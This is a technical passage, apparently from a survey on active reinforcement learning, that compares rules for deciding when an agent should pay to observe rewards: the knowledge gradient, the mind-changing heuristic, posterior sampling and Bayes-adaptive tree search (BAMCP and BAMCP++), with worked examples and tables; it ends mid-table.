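A rule that escapes the one-step trap has to value a run of queries together. The starting point for one such rule is the knowledge gradient, the expected rise in the highest posterior mean after one more observation of an arm. Powell and Ryzhov (2018), in *Optimal Learning*, credit Frazier with the name and with recognising how powerful this one-step look-ahead can be. For arm B it is zero. But with normal beliefs and normal noise, the same calculation extends easily to m observations. If the belief about an arm's average has variance v and the noise has variance σ², the posterior mean after m observations will be normally distributed around the present mean with standard deviation

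s = v √(m / (σ² + mv)).

If the arm is now a distance d behind the best alternative, the m observations are worth

s φ(d/s) − d Φ(−d/s)

per remaining trial, where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. The agent can multiply this by the number of trials left, subtract the cost of m queries, and ask if the result is positive for any m.

Krueger and colleagues knew of no efficient way to compute the multi-step version for yes/no rewards in general, so they treated the beliefs and the noise as normal. For a single arm, we can check this approximation by summing over the possible numbers of successes. The table shows this check for arm B, using a normal belief with the same mean and variance as Beta(2, 2).

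| Observations of B | Exact value per remaining trial | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0.038 | 0.036 |
| perfect information | 0.051 | 0.048 |

The approximation is good except at the first observation. A normal posterior mean can take any value, so under the formula even one observation has some chance of raising B above A.

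The mind-changing cost heuristic, which Krueger and colleagues introduced, avoids this calculation. It estimates how many queries in a row it would take to bring the second-best arm level with the best, and pays only if that many are affordable. The agent queries as long as

c · m < α · R.

R is the regret the agent expects if it commits to the current best arm for all remaining rounds, which equals the value of perfect information over those rounds. α is an adjustable parameter. To find m, the heuristic computes 2((q + 1)g)² for each arm other than the best, where q is the number of times the agent has observed the arm and g is how far the arm's posterior mean is below the best arm's. m is the smallest of these values, rounded up, with a minimum of 1. The formula uses a square because a posterior mean typically needs four times as many observations to move twice as far. If the agent has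 observed B 20 times and B's posterior mean is still 0.1 below the best arm's, m is 9.

At the start of the example, m is 1 and R is 0.0512 times the number of trials left. With α = 1, the agent would start querying with as few as 10 trials left, although the two-query plan needs about 45 in total. Setting α to 0.2 would raise the minimum to 49.

Krueger and colleagues tested the mind-changing heuristic on arms with yes/no rewards over 10,000 rounds, with query costs of 2 and 50. They compared it with the multi-step knowledge gradient and with two rules that ignore the cost: querying in round t with probability 1/t, and querying until a standard bandit algorithm called DMED selects only one arm. DMED also chose the arms for all the other rules. The heuristic never quite beat the best of its competitors, but it was more robust to changes in the cost. The 1/t rule makes about 10 queries in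 10,000 rounds regardless of the cost, so its total query cost is about 20 at the lower cost per query and 490 at the higher one.

A second test, with c = 2, compared the heuristic with DMED stopped at a time fixed in advance. One of the six arms gave a reward with probability 0.7, one with probability 0.5, and the other four with probability 0.4. The heuristic had slightly lower average regret and was much less sensitive to α than DMED was to the stopping time. This matters because an agent facing a new problem can't try out different stopping times first.

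Schulze and Evans adapted the heuristic to Markov decision processes. Their agent queries whenever

c · μ < E · (Q_max − V).

E is again the number of episodes remaining, V is the value of the best policy the agent knows, and Q_max is the value of the best policy still consistent with its evidence. The number of queries needed to change the agent's choice of policy is hard to estimate when there are many states, so μ, a setting the designer has to tune, replaces it. The largest total reward possible in an episode is an upper bound on Q_max.

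If that bound is 1, V is 0.6, c is 0.5 and μ is 10, the agent queries as long as more than 12 episodes remain. But the test is the same in every state, so unlike the VOI rule, it gives the agent no reason to skip the corridor in Late Fork.

### Stopping rules from confidence bounds

Both the knowledge gradient and the bandit form of the mind-changing heuristic use a posterior. Tucker and colleagues decide when to stop from confidence intervals, which contain the true averages with high probability whatever the prior. The simplest of their methods fixes the number of observations in advance. If a standard bandit algorithm has regret of at most K√m over its first m rounds, then observing the first m rewards and no more gives a total regret of at most cm + TK/√m. This is smallest at

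m = (TK / 2c)^(2/3).

With K = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the agent should make 292 observations if each costs 1, and 22 if each costs 50. The rule matches the worst-case rate, but it gives the same number of observations for easy problems as for hard ones.

The Worth-it-Width algorithm adapts to the problem by observing rewards only until its confidence intervals show either which arm is better or that the gap is too small to be worth resolving. A gap counts as too small if it is below the cube root of 8c log(2kT/δ)/T, where c is the cost of an observation, T the number of rounds, k the number of arms and δ the allowed probability of error. For two arms, 10,000 rounds, c = 1 and δ = 0.05, this threshold is about 0.22. A version that didn't stop for small gaps did about as well when the arms were far apart and much worse when they were close.

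A third rule, Delta Max Regret, comes closest to a value of information. The agent computes an upper bound on future regret and queries if one more observation would lower the bound by more than c. The rule looks only one step ahead but avoids the problem with arm B, because an observation can tighten a confidence bound without changing which arm looks best.

Tucker and colleagues compared these rules with the mind-changing heuristic on two yes/no arms at c = 1. Delta Max Regret did at least as well as Worth-it-Width throughout, but neither it nor the heuristic was better everywhere. The heuristic commits earlier and picks the wrong arm more often. These mistakes lose little reward when the gap between the arms is small or the horizon is short, but Delta Max Regret did better with larger gaps and longer horizons.

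Delta Max Regret also works when each round brings a new context, such as a different reader of a news site. The agent may then have good reason to resume querying after a pause, as it may in an environment with several states. On records of article clicks from Yahoo's front page, the rule did as well as a linear model that Tucker and colleagues had trained on all the data without counting the cost of labels.

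Schur and colleagues extend the theory to arms with different query costs and correlated rewards. Their algorithm, C3-GP, keeps a Gaussian process belief and can learn about an expensive arm by querying cheaper ones nearby. In simulations where one arm cost more than the rest, its regret hardly changed as that cost rose, while the regret of Tucker and colleagues' algorithms grew. Part of the difference arose because those algorithms assume a single cost, which the experiment set to that of the most expensive arm. But the theoretical bound improves even when all costs are equal. For independent arms, it grows with the number of arms to the power 1/3 instead of 2/3, so with 50 arms the factor is 3.7 instead of 13.6.

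### Deciding whether to ask a user what they meant

The same comparison applies when a language model receives an ambiguous request and can either act on its best guess or ask a question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that keeps a weighted list of things the user might mean. For each candidate question, it simulates possible answers, revises the weights after each, and scores the best action it could then take. It asks only if the average score, minus the cost of the question and the answer, is higher than the value of acting at once.

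One test of REVOIR used ADAPT, a benchmark in which an assistant prepares meals for a simulated user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Without examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied about 50% of the preferences, nearly the same as an assistant that always asks, while asking one eleventh as many questions. With examples, it satisfied 56 to 59%, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005 on a scale where satisfying every preference scores 1, so REVOIR skipped only questions that it estimated to have almost no value.

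On a second benchmark, of ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried a version that valued clarifying questions by how much they reduced uncertainty about the user's intent. This version was about as accurate as REVOIR when the assistant's first answer was final, but it asked more clarifying questions. REVOIR asked less often when the user could correct a wrong answer afterwards, because a correction supplies much of the same information. Language models simulated the users and scored the answers in this test. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user's decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases.

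REVOIR values each question as if the assistant will act immediately after one answer, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that this makes its estimate myopic. If a request is unclear in two ways and neither answer alone would change what the assistant does, REVOIR assigns each question a value of zero, just as greedy VOI does with the two unknown rewards on one route.

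## Posterior sampling and Monte Carlo estimates of performance

An agent that knows which rewards are worth querying still has to choose actions under uncertainty. Krueger and colleagues use posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one environment from its posterior and follows the optimal policy for that environment. Thompson described the idea in 1933, and researchers call it Thompson sampling when they apply it to bandits. Strens applied it to Markov decision processes in 2000 as a heuristic called Bayesian Dynamic Programming. Osband, Van Roy and Russo gave the first performance guarantee in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013), where they call the method posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL).

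### One sampled environment per episode

PSRL repeats four steps in each episode:

1. Draw an environment from the posterior. The draw fixes a value for every unknown reward and transition probability.
2. Compute the optimal policy for that environment.
3. Follow this policy to the end of the episode.
4. Update the posterior on the transitions and rewards seen along the way.

The agent chooses each policy with the posterior probability that it is the best one. While the posterior is wide, successive draws differ, so the agent tries different policies. As the posterior narrows, the draws become more similar and the agent explores less.

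Keeping the same sampled environment for a whole episode matters when a reward is far away. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) uses a chain of states in which only an agent that goes right at every step earns anything on average. In a chain of ten states with ten-step episodes, an agent that picks left or right at random at each step succeeds once in 1,024 episodes. A PSRL agent that samples an environment with a high reward at the far end goes straight there.

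In each episode, the agent draws one sample from the posterior and solves one ordinary planning problem. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, solving that problem backwards from the last step takes about S²AH multiplications, or 2,000 for the ten-state chain. Solving the Bayes-adaptive MDP would instead require planning over every belief the agent might hold.

### How much regret to expect

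The guarantee relies on the true environment and the sampled one having the same probability distribution, given everything the agent has seen. Their best achievable returns are therefore equal on average, so an episode's expected regret is the expected difference between what the chosen policy would earn in the sampled environment and what it earns in the true one. That difference can be large only if the sampled environment is wrong about the states the agent visits. The agent collects evidence about those states as it visits them, so the error shrinks.

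From this, Osband and colleagues prove that expected regret over T steps grows no faster than HS√(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Osband and Van Roy improve the bound to H√(SAT) for priors that give each state-action pair an independent Dirichlet distribution over next states. In *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, Goo and Hong (2026) obtain the same rate for any prior, including one that makes rewards depend on each other or on transitions. They also let rewards and transitions vary with the step within the episode. For that larger class of problems, no algorithm can achieve a better rate under every prior.

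These bounds describe how regret grows but give little information about short runs. With its constants included, Osband and Van Roy's bound is 10H√(SAT log(4SAT)). For ten states, two actions and ten-step episodes with rewards between 0 and 1, this is larger than the maximum possible regret until about 4 million steps, or 400,000 episodes.

PSRL does far better than that in practice. On RiverSwim, a six-state chain in which the agent swims against a current to reach a large reward, Osband and colleagues measured a total regret of about 69 over 10,000 steps, compared with 1,260 for UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm with similar guarantees. In Osband and Van Roy's tests on chains of 2 to 100 states, PSRL found the optimal policy in every run.

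All three bounds are averages over the prior. *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (Boone, Kone and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody has yet proved a bound for unmodified PSRL that holds in the worst environment regardless of the prior.

### Why a sampled environment gives no reason to query

Everything above assumes that observing rewards does not reduce the agent's return. When each observation subtracts c from the return, PSRL never requests one. A sampled environment specifies the reward distributions, and the agent plans as though they were correct, so a query can only lower the planned return, as it does when planning on the average model. This holds for every environment the agent could sample, so sampling more of them doesn't help.

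The last part of the guarantee fails. The sampled and true environments still have the same distribution, but the agent's visits no longer reduce its uncertainty about rewards.

In the earlier example, arm A always gives a reward of 0.6, and arm B gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability, for which the agent has a Beta(2, 2) belief with mean 0.5. A PSRL agent draws a value above 0.6 for arm B with probability 0.352, so it takes B in about 35% of rounds, and without queries this rate never changes. Averaged over the prior, an agent that knew B's true average could earn 0.651 per round, while the PSRL agent earns 0.565. Over 1,000 rounds the PSRL agent's expected regret is 86, compared with 51 for an agent that always takes A. Trying B without observing the reward lowers the expected return and teaches the agent nothing, which is why Krueger and colleagues say that a bandit agent should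 explore an arm it believes to be inferior only if it will query it.

Optimistic algorithms fail for the same reason. They add a bonus to each uncertain reward and follow the best policy for the resulting environment. Schulze and Evans point out that these algorithms temporarily treat the optimistic environment as known, and an optimal agent in a known environment never queries. If the bonus shrinks only when the agent sees a reward, optimism does even worse than posterior sampling here. Once the bonus lifts arm B above 0.6, the agent takes B in all 1,000 rounds without querying, so the bonus never shrinks and the expected regret is 151. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent would see B's lower-than-expected rewards and soon correct its estimate.

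Q-learning reaches the same result without a model of the environment. It keeps an estimate of each action's Q-value and moves it towards the reward received plus the best estimated Q-value at the next state. An action with a query and the same action without one count as separate actions, and the true Q-value of the action with the query is always lower by c. As its estimates improve, the learner avoids queries more reliably, but random exploration still causes some. If the learner acts at random 10% of the time and half of its random actions include a query, it queries the reward in about 5% of steps, whether or not that reward could affect its policy.

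Unlike planning in the Bayes-adaptive MDP, these three methods do not include beliefs in the state, so the agent needs a separate rule for queries.

Boone and colleagues similarly separate the decision to explore from the choice of how to explore, but in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent observes rewards without querying for them. They do so because the optimal policy for a sampled environment can gather information slowly. Their algorithm, π₀-PSRL, draws one environment per episode and checks whether the optimal policy for that environment is also optimal under the average rewards and transitions seen so far. If so, the agent follows the best policy it knows. If not, it spends the episode on a fixed exploration policy, π₀. Boone and colleagues prove that regret grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes, provided that π₀ can reach every state-action pair and that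 the true environment has a single optimal policy.

The same check could in principle trigger queries. Uncertainty about an unavoidable reward would never trigger one, but the check doesn't account for c or the number of episodes left.

### Asking on the first N visits

The simplest separate rule is First-N, under which the agent queries each state-action pair only on its first N visits, while PSRL still chooses the actions. Schulze and Evans instead combined First-N with Q-learning. They excluded a pair from random exploration once the agent had queried it N times, because further visits without a query would give no information about the reward.

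First-N does not distinguish useful rewards from useless ones, so in Late Fork it queries rewards along the whole corridor. But the total cost of these queries does not grow with the number of episodes. With four corridor steps and a query cost of 0.5, First-N earned 26.1 out of a possible 30 over 30 episodes and 46.3 out of 50 over 50 episodes, about 4 short both times.

A single value of N suits every reward only when the rewards are about equally noisy. Schulze and Evans acknowledge that similar noise levels helped First-N in their tests, where every reward was 0 or 1. They contrast this with an environment where some rewards have a variance of 1 and others have a variance of 1,000. Estimating the means of the noisier rewards to the same precision takes 1,000 times as many queries.

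An agent that keeps sampling from its posterior after its last query continues to lose reward because of its remaining uncertainty. With a standard normal prior and noise variance 1, 25 queries reduce the posterior standard deviation of a reward to about 0.2. If two actions have posterior means 0.1 apart after 25 queries each, a PSRL agent will draw them in the wrong order 36% of the time. Over 4,000 episodes, it loses about 144 in expected reward this way and learns nothing about either action's reward. It could avoid this loss by planning with the posterior mean rewards once it stops querying.

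### Simulating whole lifetimes to choose N

Krueger and colleagues choose N with an algorithm called Simulated Query Rollout (SQR). For each candidate N, the agent draws an environment from its posterior and simulates the rest of its lifetime there. The simulated agent starts with the real agent's current beliefs and does not know which environment was drawn. It queries on its first N visits to each state-action pair and updates its beliefs as the real agent would. SQR records the total return minus query costs, repeats the process in other sampled environments, and picks the N with the highest average.

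The simulated agent has to learn and then uses what it has learned, so this procedure includes the value of the information gained from queries, unlike planning in one sampled environment. For a simple bandit, the averages can be calculated exactly. The table shows them for arms A and B with c = 0.5 and 1,000 trials, where the agent queries B exactly N times and then commits to the arm with the higher posterior mean.

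| Queries of B (N) | Gain per later trial | Net gain over 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 27.8 |
| 10 | 0.038 | 32.1 |
| 20 | 0.044 | 31.0 |
| 50 | 0.048 | 15.6 |

The net gain hardly changes between N = 10 and N = 20, so a rough choice of N is good enough here, but a choice as far off as N = 50 halves the gain.

With one lifetime per candidate, the simulation results could easily be wrong even about this. B is no better than A in most sampled environments and much better in a few, so the net gain for N = 10 has a standard deviation of about 95 across lifetimes. To estimate the difference between N = 10 and N = 50 with a standard error of 5, SQR would need roughly 700 independent lifetimes for each value of N.

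In a Markov decision process, each simulated episode also requires solving a separate planning problem. Simulating five candidates once each over 4,096 episodes means solving 20,480 problems, and simulating 700 lifetimes for each candidate would mean solving about 14 million. The real PSRL agent solves only 4,096 in its lifetime. Krueger and colleagues therefore use SQR only to choose among a small set of query strategies.

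Approximate SQR (ASQR), which takes less computation, assumes that the agent learns the queried rewards directly, without travelling to the states where they occur. If the transitions are known, a simulated agent that has received all its observations at once has nothing more to learn, so solving one planning problem can replace simulating thousands of episodes. ASQR overestimates the value of queries about states that are hard to reach, because it ignores the wait for the information and the return that the agent gives up on the way there.

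The best N also depends on how many trials remain. With 100 trials left instead of 1,000, the best N for arm B falls to 2, for a net gain of only 0.8. Krueger and colleagues therefore tested ASQR in the loop, which chooses N again at the start of every episode. Rechoosing N this often with full SQR and five candidates would require solving about 42 million planning problems over 4,096 episodes, even with one lifetime per candidate.

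### How many samples an estimate needs

The value-of-information rule also averages over sampled environments. This Monte Carlo estimate is correct on average, but it can be far off when the sample is small and the gain is concentrated in a few environments.

Suppose knowing a certain reward changes the best policy in 5% of environments and is worth 2 per episode in those. Its value of information is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. A single sampled environment gives an estimate of 0 with probability 95% and 2 with probability 5%. The variance of one sample is 0.05 × 4 − 0.1² = 0.19, so the standard error of an average of n samples is √(0.19/n). Reducing the standard error to 0.02, a fifth of the value being estimated, takes 475 samples.

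A 4 × 4 grid with four moves has 64 state-action pairs. For each pair, the agent needs an informed policy in each of the 475 environments, so one update of its query rule requires solving 64 × 475 = 30,400 planning problems. Repeating the update in each of 4,096 episodes would require solving about 125 million.

#### Ways to save computation

The figure of 475 assumes that the informed and ignorant policies are scored in the same sampled environment, a method statisticians call common random numbers. Some environments have high rewards everywhere and some have low ones, and comparing both policies in the same environment cancels most of that variation. If returns vary between environments with a standard deviation of 3, scoring the two policies in separately drawn environments gives the difference a variance of about 18. A standard error of 0.02 then requires 45,000 pairs of samples. SQR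 should also test every candidate N in the same environments, since only their relative performance matters.

The agent can also reuse one set of 475 environments for all 64 pairs instead of drawing new ones for each pair. Greedy VOI then needs only one ignorant policy, which the agent scores once in each environment. Each pair still needs its own informed policies, so the agent must still solve 30,400 planning problems. Sharing the samples also means that one unusual set can distort all 64 estimates together.

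When the transitions are known and the rewards are independent, greedy VOI does not need samples of the other rewards. The informed agent's policy depends only on the one reward it has learned, and returns are linear in the rewards, so the other rewards can stay at their posterior means. The estimate is then an average over one unknown reward. Using 100 evenly spread values for each pair requires solving 6,400 planning problems and introduces no random error. This shortcut does not work for omniscient VOI, because its informed agent adapts to every reward in the environment.

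#### Bias from picking the best estimate

Some estimates are nested, meaning that the agent uses simulations both to choose a policy within each sampled environment and to average over environments. The highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average. Suppose two policies are equally good, and the agent estimates each one's return with an independent error of standard deviation 0.2. The higher of the two estimates exceeds the true return by 0.11 on average. An observation that could never improve the agent's return would then appear to be worth 0.11, slightly more than the useful one above.

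Sampling more environments doesn't remove this bias, because it arises in each one. Simulating each policy four times as often halves the bias. The agent can also choose the policy with one set of simulations and estimate its value with a second, independent set. That estimate can be too low on average, because the agent sometimes chooses an inferior policy, but it can't be too high on average. In small environments, the agent can avoid the bias by solving each planning problem exactly.

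### The chain and long-Y experiments

Krueger and colleagues compared these rules on the ten-state chain, an environment called long-Y, and a 4 × 4 grid. Long-Y, also of length 10, is a corridor that splits at the end, and only its last two states are worth querying. The grid has rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 along its diagonal and 0 everywhere else. Each run lasted 4,096 episodes, with a query cost of 1 or 10, and the agents knew the number of episodes in advance.

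Two baselines used a fixed number of queries. One queried each state-action pair on its first 25 visits. The other had the same total budget but could use it on any state-action pairs. On the chain, with ten states and two actions, that budget is 500 queries, which cost 0.12 per episode at c = 1 and 1.22 at c = 10. An agent that queries at every step uses them up in 50 episodes, possibly before it has learned anything about the far end of the chain.

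The VOI agents did better on long-Y because they did not query the corridor. At c = 10, 25 queries of a single corridor state waste 250 units of return. The agents that used ASQR did better on the chain, which has far fewer useless queries to avoid and where the VOI agents queried too much. The results on the grid were similar. Krueger and colleagues conclude from these results that it helps to update the query rule during the run and to query some state-action pairs more than others.

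Every Monte Carlo estimate in the comparison used a single sampled environment, so the results do not show which method is better in principle. In the example where a reward is worth 0.1 per episode, the VOI rule with k = 1, c = 1 and 4,096 episodes left should give about 410 queries, but with one sample it gives either none or 8,192.

Krueger and colleagues noticed that this noise led their VOI agents to make relatively few queries in the early episodes, when information is most useful. Learning a reward can be valuable on average but make no difference in most sampled environments. If it matters in 5% of them, an agent that draws one new sample per episode has a 36% chance of going 20 episodes without finding a reason to query that reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest sampling more environments or using confidence bounds, and say that more samples can improve performance significantly.

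The noise can also cause unnecessary queries. With 50 episodes left and c = 10, the same reward justifies only half a query under the rule, but one sample in 20 will lead to 10 queries. An agent that repeats the estimate every episode has many chances to draw a high one and act on it. This may partly explain why the VOI agents queried so much overall, along with the generous setting of k = 1.

The baselines, however, had an advantage that an agent in a new environment would lack, because Krueger and colleagues set the number of queries at 25 by hand after earlier experiments. They note that this would not generally be possible in real applications. They also describe their experiments as limited in scope and caution against reading them as a rigorous evaluation of the algorithms.

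### Making posterior sampling cheaper

Drawing an environment was easy in these experiments because each reward had its own normal belief, but in larger problems it can be the hardest step. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling* assumes that the agent samples the posterior exactly, which Goo and Hong acknowledge may be difficult for a general prior. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) identifies planning as a second obstacle, since the agent must still solve every environment it draws. The paper uses a language model to carry out the steps of PSRL. In the word game Wordle, for instance, the model generates both the posterior and the sample from it.

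*Posterior Sampling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents what it calls the first truly scalable approximation of PSRL that still learns a model of the environment. However, approximating the posterior can add regret. *Isoperimetry is All We Need* (2024) proves that if the approximation differs from the true posterior by ε in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra regret in an episode is at most proportional to the episode length times √ε. Reducing this bound to a tenth therefore requires reducing ε to a hundredth. The error should also shrink as the agent learns, because earlier work on bandits found that a constant error can make regret grow linearly with time. The algorithm in *Isoperimetry is All We Need* samples with a Markov chain method and adjusts its settings to reach a chosen accuracy.

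Ho, Singh and Guo (2026), in *Bayesian Learning for the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, remove the separate planning step by keeping a posterior over the optimal Q-values. Their agent can then draw a set of Q-values and take the action with the highest one in each state. The Q-values are not directly observable, but each observed reward should equal, apart from noise, the Q-value of the action taken minus the expected best Q-value at the next state. That relation supplies the likelihood for Bayes' rule. On variants of Deep Sea, a standard test of exploration, the method needed less data than some competing Bayesian methods. However, the sampling now involves part of the computation that planning required. Ho and colleagues derive exact probabilities for which action is optimal in a special case, but computing them scales poorly with the number of states and actions, so they also use Monte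 Carlo methods.

Ho and colleagues' agent observes every reward. If its reward queries were limited, it would need a separate rule for choosing when to query, as PSRL does.

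## Planning ahead over future queries by tree search

The states of a Bayes-adaptive MDP include the agent's belief, so a tree search can treat a query as another action and simulate its consequences. Unlike posterior sampling, it needs no separate rule for queries. The full MDP is too large to solve, but the agent only has to choose well from its current state and belief. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) introduced Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning (BAMCP), an algorithm that makes this choice using thousands of simulated futures.

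### The four steps of a simulation

BAMCP grows a tree of possible futures. The root is the agent's present state and belief, and each branch is an action followed by something the agent might then observe, so each node stands for one possible history. A simulation starts by drawing an environment from the posterior and then goes through four steps:

1. Selection. At each node already in the tree, the search takes the action with the highest value of Q + u √(log N / Nₐ). Q is the average return that earlier simulations earned after this action, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the node, Nₐ is the number that took the action, and u is a constant. The sampled environment supplies the next state.
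2. Expansion. When the simulation reaches a history that is not yet in the tree, the search adds one node for it.
3. Rollout. From there, a simple rollout policy chooses the remaining actions up to the horizon, without adding nodes. BAMCP uses a Q-learner trained on the agent's real experience, with some random actions mixed in.
4. Backup. At every node the simulation passed through, the search adds the return from that point onward to the average for the action taken.

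The selection rule, known as UCT, treats each node as a bandit problem. Suppose 1,000 simulations have passed through a node with u = 3. One action has an average of 7.5 after 900 tries, and another has an average of 7.0 after 100. Their scores are 7.76 and 7.79, so the search tries the second action again although its average is lower.

When the simulations run out, the agent takes the action with the highest average at the root. It then updates its posterior on what it actually observes and starts a new search.

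### One environment per simulation

A tree search can simulate the Bayes-adaptive MDP directly by applying Bayes' rule at every node and drawing the next outcome from the updated belief. This is fast when the belief is a table of counts, but it can be very slow when the prior is not conjugate. BAMCP avoids these updates with root sampling, which draws one environment at the root for each simulation and uses it to generate every outcome in that simulation.

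Root sampling gives the right probabilities because the tree sorts the sampled environments by the observations they produce. In the earlier example, two equally likely environments give a reward of 1 for an action with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Of 1,000 simulations that query this action, about 500 use each environment. About 400 simulations of the first environment and 100 of the second produce a reward of 1 and reach the same node. The first environment therefore accounts for about 80% of the simulations at that node, which matches its posterior probability after a reward of 1.

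Guez and colleagues prove that this holds at every node, provided the search chooses actions without using knowledge of the sampled environment. UCT meets this condition because it uses only averages and counts. Posterior sampling does not, because it chooses the best policy for the sampled environment.

Guez and colleagues also sample lazily, drawing only the transition probabilities that a simulation needs. In a maze with 264 states, this made the search 35 times faster. BAMCP collected a total reward of 965 there, compared with 818 for the best earlier algorithm. It could also plan on an infinite grid whose rewards depended on hidden row and column parameters. The prior over these parameters has no simple update rule, but BAMCP had to approximate the posterior only at the root of the search tree. BAMCP collected less reward when the row and column parameters in its prior were swapped.

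### What queries add to the tree

Schulze and Evans apply BAMCP to active reinforcement learning by running it on the Bayes-adaptive MDP that contains each action with and without a query. The tree branches on the observed reward only after a query, but the reward counts in the backup either way. In the example above, 1,000 simulations that take the action without querying all continue to the same node, still split evenly between the two environments.

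Queries make the tree much wider. In a bandit with two yes/no arms, each step has two branches without queries, and queries add four more, for a total of six. There are therefore 6⁶ = 46,656 possible histories after six steps and 279,936 after seven. The search adds one node per simulation, so the 200,000 simulations that Schulze and Evans used could not fill the seventh level.

Many of these histories contain the same observations in a different order and lead to the same belief. Merging them shrinks the tree, but Guez and colleagues found that this improved performance only marginally. Real-valued rewards are harder because almost every simulated query returns a new value and creates a branch that no later simulation revisits.

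With finitely many possible observations and a finite horizon, BAMCP still converges to the Bayes-optimal policy as the number of simulations grows. The bonus for an action the search has not chosen recently grows with log N, so the search keeps returning to every action, including queries that did badly at first. The tree eventually covers the whole horizon. The averages then come to favor the best actions, first for the last decisions and then for earlier ones, as the share of early rollouts in each average approaches zero.

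This guarantee does not bound the number of simulations needed. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, analyse a chain of D steps on which the search can stop at any point. Stopping at once gives a reward of 1 − 1/D, each further step lowers the reward by another 1/D, and only going all the way to the end gives a reward of 1. For D = 16, the inequalities in their proof imply that UCT needs more than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ simulations to reach the end once. An exhaustive search of a binary tree of that depth would check only 65,536 paths. Incurring the penalty for several queries before using any of the answers is a milder case of the same difficulty, since the plan's estimated value falls before it rises.

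### Why BAMCP hardly ever queries

Suppose the agent has 15 trials on two arms, with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) belief about each and c = 0.5. At the start of the search, the tree contains almost nothing below the first action, so the rollouts determine the estimates. If a rollout picks arms at random for the remaining 14 trials, it earns 7 on average whether or not the first trial included a query. The search therefore estimates 0.5 + 7 = 7.5 without a query and 7.0 with one, a difference of c.

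A rollout that used the result would stay with the first arm after a reward of 1, when its mean is 0.75, and switch to the other arm after a 0. It would earn 0.625 per trial on average, so the estimate with a query would be 8.75 over 14 trials, well above 7.5.

The tree can correct the error because the search also learns which arm to choose after each observed reward. But using the result adds only 0.125 per trial, so the search has to use it on four trials to recover the query cost. Meanwhile, UCT directs most simulations to the action without the query because it looks better.

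BAMCP's rollouts are supposed to improve as the Q-learner gains real experience, but Schulze and Evans describe how this turns into a vicious circle. The Q-learner can learn about rewards only if the agent queries in the real environment. The agent does that only if simulated queries raise the return, which requires the rollouts to use what those queries reveal. The rollouts don't use it, so even after a simulated arm has given a reward ten times out of ten, they are as likely to choose the other arm.

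In the experiments, BAMCP almost never queried when it had 30 trials and queried with low probability when it had 50. A Bayes-optimal agent would have been certain to query in the first few trials in both cases.

The problem also arises when rewards are free to observe. Double-Loop is a standard test in which the agent can go around either of two loops and the better one is harder to complete. BAMCP had done very well on it with loops of length 4. Schulze and Evans lengthened the loops to 10, kept the budget at 10,000 simulations, and found that BAMCP did no better than a simple Q-learner. Exploring the harder loop is worthwhile only if the agent then goes around it many times, which rarely happened in the simulations.

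### Two repairs

Schulze and Evans's improved algorithm, BAMCP++, uses simulated queries in its rollouts. It copies the Q-learner trained on real experience at the start of each simulation and discards the copy at the end. The copy also learns from every reward that the simulated agent queries, and it then chooses the rollout's actions, favouring those with higher estimated Q-values. Each simulation covers many episodes, so a reward queried in the first can affect choices in all the later ones.

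In the example with 15 trials, suppose the copy picks the arm with the higher posterior mean 80% of the time. The rollout then earns 0.575 per trial on average, and the estimate with a query rises to 8.05. From the start, the query looks better than the unqueried action. Any rate above about 64% would be enough for this.

The other change is delayed tree expansion, in which BAMCP++ collects several rollouts from a new node before UCT starts choosing among the actions there. A single random rollout over 14 trials has a standard deviation of about 4 in this example, so one unlucky rollout can make a good query look bad. Averaging 16 rollouts reduces the standard deviation to about 1.

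Neither change affects convergence, since the tree eventually replaces the rollouts whatever policy they follow. The price is that each rollout takes longer.

### Results on bandits, forks and random environments

Schulze and Evans first compared the two algorithms on two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Each query cost 0.5, and the agents used 200,000 simulations per decision. With more than about 15 trials, BAMCP++ came close to the return of an agent that always chooses the better arm and makes three queries. Over 40 trials, that agent's expected return is 32 − 1.5 = 30.5. BAMCP's return was closer to that of an agent choosing arms at random, whose expected return is 20.

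A comparison with the Bayes-optimal policy would have been more informative. Schulze and Evans could have computed that policy exactly for a problem with only two arms, yes/no outcomes and 40 trials, although they call it hard to compute.

With fewer trials, BAMCP++ still queried too little. At a horizon of 15, it wrongly rated not querying on the first trial above querying, even after 100,000 simulations. The true difference in value between the two is small, at most about 0.2, because an agent that does not query on the first trial can still query on the second. Schulze and Evans explain that a query pays off only if the agent then acts almost without error, but the search averages over simulated futures that begin with a query, and most of these contain errors.

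On Late Fork with two corridor steps, BAMCP++ achieved close to the maximum return when it had more than 17 episodes. With 20 episodes, it learned to query with zero probability in the corridor and positive probability at the fork, as a Bayes-optimal agent would. The value-of-information rule also avoids querying in the corridor, but BAMCP++ does so without calculating a separate value for each reward.

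Schulze and Evans then compared BAMCP++ with two Q-learners, one using the first-N rule and the other the mind-changing cost heuristic. The table gives average returns with query costs subtracted. The maximum return on the forks is 1 per episode.

| Environment | Episodes | BAMCP++ | First-N | Mind-changing heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
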